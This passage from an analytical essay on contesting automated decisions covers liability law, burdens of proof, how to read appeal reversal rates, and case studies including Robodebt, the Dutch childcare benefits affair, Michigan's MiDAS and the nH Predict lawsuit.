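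*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator should have to show that its decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. EU equality law already imposes part of this burden. Once someone presents facts that suggest discrimination by race or sex in access to services, the defendant must prove that there was none.

The burden of proof has to concern something the bank could prove. It cannot prove that the applicant would have defaulted, because by its own estimate the applicant would probably have repaid. It could reasonably be required to prove that the file was correct, that it had tested the model on people like the applicant, and that it applied the same cut-off to everyone. This seems the best general alternative to making applicants build their own case, since the bank has the records and can test the model in advance. However, a bank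 that lacks the data to justify its estimates for recent migrants might avoid doing business with them, and a regulator would have to watch for that.

### Injuries from defective software

EU law will soon help some claimants with proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A substantial update counts as a new product, according to the preamble published by the Council of the European Union (2024).

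Suppose a hospital's software misses a blood clot and the patient suffers lasting injury. The patient still has to prove a defect, the injury and the link between them, but gets help at several points:

1. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form where that is proportionate.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, or the software lacks logs that the law requires, the court presumes a defect.
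3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court must then presume it.
4. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The missed clot alone would not necessarily prove a defect, because software that misses some clots may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. But if the patient showed that the software missed far more clots on images from that hospital's scanner than on images from other scanners, a defect would be likely, even if nobody could say what went wrong inside the model. The manufacturer couldn't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the radiologist missed the clot too.

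The directive does not help the refused applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A refused loan, a lost job or an act of discrimination does not count in itself. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so it would usually not apply to a bank that bought its model. National laws may differ even for the harms it covers. Baird (2026) found in September that most member states were staying close to the text but diverging on the available defences and on what counts as excessive difficulty.

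The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, which could have helped with a wider range of harms. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and has proposed no successor. An applicant in the EU must therefore rely on national law, equality law, and the GDPR's right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules.

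### Negligence when nobody could have noticed

A claim based on fault raises a question about reviewers. American courts often judge negligence by Judge Learned Hand's formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies this to a hospital that uses software because it finds tumours no doctor can see. A doctor cannot check such a result by eye, so B approaches infinity and the failure to check is not negligent. Like Green, Htin objects that laws on human oversight demand a task people cannot perform, which leaves the reviewer in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In Htin's main example, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with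 negligent homicide, while Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family. (The driver had been streaming a television show, so the case is better evidence that people stop paying attention than that they cannot follow the system.)

Htin applies the formula to only one precaution. Suppose the software wrongly clears one patient in 1,000, and each mistake causes €200,000 of harm, an average of €200 per patient. If a different test costs €50 per patient and would catch half of the mistakes, it would prevent €100 of harm per patient. The hospital would be negligent to omit it, even though its doctors could not follow the software. A court can therefore ask what the hospital could have done about the risk, without asking whether the doctor should have noticed a mistake that no doctor could see.

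Htin would also presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would give developers a reason to follow such standards, but a developer can complete all the paperwork and still sell a tool that nobody can oversee. Similarly, Bauer points out that outsiders can see whether an operator appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer can catch mistakes. In both cases, test results would be better evidence. For example, a test could measure how many planted errors the hospital's doctors found while using the software.

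Negligence law would probably not help the refused applicant much, because in many countries it rarely compensates purely financial losses.

### Group actions, fixed payments and bans

Some wrongs are impossible to prove one person at a time. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 recent migrants, and later evidence shows that a sound model would have refused 700 of them. The bank wrongly refused 300 people, but nobody can tell which. Each of the 1,000 has only a 30 per cent chance of having been wrongly refused, so each would lose a case that required proof on the balance of probabilities. If a wrongful refusal costs €1,000 on average, a court that heard the claims together could order the bank to pay €300 to each person, or €300,000 in total. The bank would pay for the harm it did, although 700 people would receive money for no loss and 300 would receive too little.

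*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that this ability to prove harm at the level of a group is a reason to design AI laws with class actions in mind. If one model replaces hundreds of loan officers, everyone it refuses may have the same complaint. But if a chatbot tells each applicant something different, a court may find that their claims have too little in common. Lawmakers can make group claims easier by holding the model's provider liable, because a fault in the model affects the customers of every bank that uses it. However, American courts have often hesitated to rely on statistics in class actions, so a claim like the migrants' might still fail.

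A law could also require fixed payments without a lawsuit. The bank might owe an applicant €200 whenever it had to reverse a refusal because of wrong data, or whenever it missed a deadline. If that happened 50 times a day, the bank would pay €10,000 daily, which would give it good reason to check its files earlier. But a fixed payment compensates only for failures that somebody discovers, and the applicant may have needed the loan far more than €200. The Product Liability Directive allows national compensation schemes for people who cannot recover damages from anyone, but only for injuries that the Directive covers.

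The Houston settlement suggests a stricter rule, that an operator may not rely on a system's output if the affected person cannot test it. This would ban far less than a rule against opaque models. The bank could keep a model that nobody can trace if it let applicants check their data and rerun their applications, and published how well the model predicts for people like them. The bank would have to stop using a model if the provider refused to allow this.

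Such a rule can still end the use of a system. The American Federation of Teachers announced that the settlement had in practice ended dismissals based on these scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. If the scores identified poor teachers better than head teachers did, students lost something. The judge did not have to decide whether the scores were better than head teachers' judgment. The teachers' own expert accepted that there was fairly good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

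## What happens when people do contest automated decisions?

The Houston teachers had a union that could pay for lawyers and an expert. Most people who receive an automated decision have no such support, and many drop out before anyone considers their case. To succeed, a person has to find out that a system was involved, know that they can object, file a challenge, get a hearing and obtain a remedy that still helps. The figures for these stages come from different countries and different kinds of decision, so multiplying them would not give a valid overall success rate, but they show that nearly every stage stops many people.

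### Finding out and filing

In the Dutch data protection authority's 2026 survey of 1,480 residents, nearly two in five did not know of their right to human intervention. PPC Land reports that 87 per cent of respondents thought an algorithm was probably responsible when advertisements followed someone around the internet. Only 39 per cent thought so when several large employers rejected an applicant, and 36 per cent when someone on a housing list was never invited to a viewing. The housing example was the real case of a man named Jason, who asked for his data and discovered that software had excluded him because of an error in calculating his income.

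In response to another question, 19 per cent, or about 280 people, said they had experienced an unfavourable decision that an organisation could not explain. About 125 of them complained to the organisation, 14 went to the authority, and 110 complained to nobody. Among those who did not complain, 31 per cent did not know that they could and 27 per cent did not know where or how. These decisions were not necessarily automated. The numbers are rough because only 15 per cent of the people invited completed the questionnaire.

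Patients in American health insurance usually know that they have been refused, and their doctors can appeal for them, but few appeals follow. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They require approval in advance for many treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals. That left about 3.6 million unchallenged. (The data cover all refusals and do not show which ones involved AI.)

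### Getting a hearing and a remedy

People appeal far more often when filing an appeal takes little effort. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge decisions to remove their posts, suspend their accounts or make their content less visible. They can complain to the platform, and then to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission, users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. The figures do not separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

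Very few of these disputes reach an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. The Sun (Malaysia) reports that just over 3,300 were within the centre's scope and that the centre decided about 1,500. Dawn reports that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were often slow to act, and that the centre criticised YouTube in particular. YouTube replied that the centre lacked adequate safeguards for users' private data.

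Users who get an outside decision have a reasonable chance of winning. In the first half of 2025, the dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52 per cent of the platforms' decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert. But under the act these rulings don't bind the platforms, so a user who wins may still not get the account back.

People who want a platform to remove something have done worse. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites a test by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. The group reported illegal content and complained when platforms left it up. In 2024, 24 per cent of those complaints succeeded, but in 2025 only 7.2 per cent did.

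A remedy can also come too late to help much. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial refusal delayed post-hospital care by an average of five to six days. A patient who wins may have spent those days in a hospital bed, at a daily charge, instead of starting rehabilitation.

### How to read a reversal rate

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and the bank reverses 80 of those refusals. The share of all its refusals that were wrong could be very different from 80 per cent, because 900 people never appealed. Even assuming that the bank decided every appeal correctly, that share could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if it was right about all 900, to 98 per cent, if it was wrong about all of them.

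If people appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of those appeals, the true share of wrong refusals lies between *ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*). This range is 1 − *a* wide, so it narrows only when people appeal a larger share of refusals. A higher success rate moves the range upwards.

The same calculation works for Medicare. The June 2024 figures below come from two investigations by the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General: *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Some details come from KFF's summary of them. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires advance approval for only a few services.

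| Type of request | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
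| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

Appeals over skilled nursing succeeded more than twice as often as appeals over long-term hospitals, but people who were refused skilled nursing were less likely to appeal. The minimum share of refusals that were wrong was therefore similar, at 17 per cent for skilled nursing and 13 per cent for long-term hospitals.

These ranges still assume that every appeal ended correctly, which is doubtful. KFF points out that an insurer may prefer to give in, because if it upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. A patient's doctor may also have sent a missing document after the refusal, so the insurer could have been right based on the file it had.

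Companies can also leave outcomes out of their figures. Maynard, a blogger who analysed the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, calculated a reversal rate of 39.1 per cent from the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google Search had another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes. The combined rate could therefore be anywhere from 28 per cent, if Google Search reversed none of the decisions, to 56 per cent, if it reversed them all.

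Checking decisions that nobody appealed can narrow the range. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts compared each file with Medicare's rules, and doctors judged whether the treatment was necessary. From these reviews, the office estimated that 13.3 per cent of the refusals should have been approvals under those rules, with a margin of error from 8.9 to 19.3 per cent.

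That is far below the success rate on appeal, which was more than 80 per cent that year. Yet insurers had corrected only 2.8 per cent of all refusals within three months, or about one in five of the wrong ones. In the sample, every patient who appealed a wrong refusal won, so the other four in five wrong refusals seem to have stood mainly because nobody appealed them.

The sample also suggests that many successful appeals did not correct a mistake. Patients appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals in 2019, so insurers must have reversed at least 6 per cent of all refusals, about twice the watchdog's figure of 2.8 per cent. Some of those reversals may have taken longer than three months, and the two figures cover different sets of insurers. Documents that arrived late probably explain some of the remaining gap.

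### Robodebt

Reversal rates cannot show whether an organisation learns from the cases it loses. Three well-known failures in public administration give better evidence on this, though in all three an official could have followed much of the logic behind the decisions.

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual totals. The system divided the annual total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

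Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Their income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would record A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded repayment from people who could not produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier.

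The Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. People could identify the error without access to source code. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law.

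Individuals won their cases without stopping the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal and carried on as before. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not rely on the ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could decide whether the method was lawful. It conceded that the method was unlawful in November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government later refunded the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

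### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and demanded it back from those it suspected of fraud or error. Under its strict reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs lost the whole allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all €10,000. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

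Part of this system was opaque. From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases to choose which applications staff should check. One of its factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the model had selected those applications. But the demand for full repayment did the most financial damage, and any official could understand that rule. People also chose to use nationality, which the data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

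The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had gone to court and lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents at one agency, helped expose the affair by repeatedly finding that the tax authority had withheld documents. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of those parents in 2017, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

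Parents could not dispute a risk score they had never heard of. When the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the risks it exists to prevent, it still gives the example of people who do not know that an algorithm has profiled them as possible fraudsters. But even a parent who knew everything about the model would have faced the same repayment rule in the same courts.

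### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' statements with employers' records. It could spread a worker's earnings over a whole three-month quarter, so that someone who had lost a job in the fifth week appeared to have been working while on benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds.

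The state later reviewed its fraud findings from the first two years, and the journalist Robert Charette reported the results in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. About 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 findings that involved staff. The staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. But the 44 per cent error rate shows that involving staff was far from enough to make the findings reliable.

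These percentages are better evidence than a reversal rate, because the state re-examined cases whether or not the person had appealed. Many people had missed the 30-day appeal deadline because they learned of the accusation only when the state took their money. Lawyers for unemployed workers noticed how many of their clients faced the same accusation and sued in federal court in 2015. The state's auditor general published criticism in 2016, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

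### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A current American lawsuit concerns a less transparent tool, nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how much care they will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after a few weeks and rejected an appeal. According to the complaint, as described in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, Lokken stayed in the nursing facility for another year until he died, and that year cost about $150,000. The plaintiffs also allege that staff had to follow the tool's predictions or face discipline, and could not show its reports to patients or their doctors.

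UnitedHealth denies this, saying that medical directors make the coverage decisions and that the tool only helps plan care (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

The best-known claim about the tool is the plaintiffs' allegation, in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), that it is wrong 90 per cent of the time. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this figure is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. If both figures are right and apply to refusals, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 to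 99.98 per cent.

The watchdog's data do not resolve the question either. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals of skilled nursing care that patients appealed in 2024, but those were refusals to admit patients, while the lawsuit is mainly about when to stop paying for patients already in a facility. The watchdog also did not report whether nH Predict played any part in the refusals it counted.

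Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims rest on the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth stated that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore win by proving that software made the decisions instead, without showing how it reached any estimate.

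None of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Tunheim excused them, partly because appealing looked futile if their allegations were true. The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth issued new denials after patients won appeals, and paid the few claims that got near the final level so that none could go to court. The Australian government's cancellation of Masterton's debt had a similar effect.

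In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, what it is meant to do, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. It may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool, because the court was not persuaded that they mattered to a contract claim. If the plaintiffs had argued that the predictions were medically unsound, they would have needed much of that material.

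The plaintiffs may not have to identify which refusals were wrong to get damages. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes, as one measure of damages, the extra amount that customers paid for a plan in which doctors were supposed to decide. Everyone who bought the plan would have lost that amount, including people who were correctly refused coverage. In August 2026 UnitedHealth was asking to add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

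*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027, four years after they sued. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients in a separate case against the insurer Cigna asked a California court in October 2026 to approve a class of three million people.

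### What the successful challenges had in common

People who won mostly did so by comparing the decision with facts or rules from outside the system. Robodebt's victims used their payslips, Jason used his real income, and the reviewers in the Medicare sample used Medicare's own rules. One insurer refused a 76-year-old a walking frame because the patient already had a cane and the insurer's internal criteria allowed only one walking aid every five years, a limit Medicare does not have.

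Reviewers sometimes did better than the system because they had facts it lacked, such as details on a payslip that an annual total leaves out. But in the wrong refusals that the watchdog examined, the insurer often already had all the information it needed. One insurer asked for proof that a patient had used a drug before, although that proof was already in the file. In such cases the reviewer only had to read the file and apply the correct rule.

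Outside help also mattered, because lawyers, doctors, an ombudsman and journalists saw many cases and could recognise a pattern, whereas a single claimant might assume the mistake was their own. But winning one case seldom changed how the organisation treated everyone else. Carney's tribunal ruling should have made the Australian government reconsider every debt based on averaging. The reasoning took only a few pages, so the agency could not have claimed that it was too hard to understand. A law could require an agency that loses an appeal to look for other people with the same problem, correct their cases too, and publish what it found.

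### When the system is better than its reviewers

The three public failures are poor evidence about highly capable systems, because the software was worse at the task than a clerk with the right documents. But they do show that greater capability would not prevent every kind of mistake. No system, however intelligent, can work out someone's earnings in a particular fortnight from the annual total alone. A claimant with a payslip could correct a more capable system's estimate as easily as they could have corrected Robodebt's.

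We can learn much less from these cases about disagreements over judgement, because in most of them the person who reversed the decision had better facts or the correct rule. None shows a reviewer with the same information reliably outperforming a system that is better at the task. Experience with weaker systems could even mislead reviewers into reversing too many decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 refusals and only 20 are wrong. If 100 people appeal and reviewers reverse 80 of the refusals, at least 60 of those reversals are mistakes, even if all 20 people who were wrongly refused appealed. The credit officers who spoiled more decisions than they corrected had the same problem.

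A low reversal rate would be as hard to interpret as the radiologists' falling rate of rejected alerts, because reviewers also uphold a system's wrong decisions when they cannot recognise its mistakes. Random samples of unchallenged decisions would help only if someone could tell whether those decisions were right. The watchdog's doctors could read a file and agree on whether the patient needed the treatment. If a system were better than those doctors at predicting which patients would recover at home, investigators, like a lender's supervisor, would have to see what happened to some patients who received care the system would have refused.
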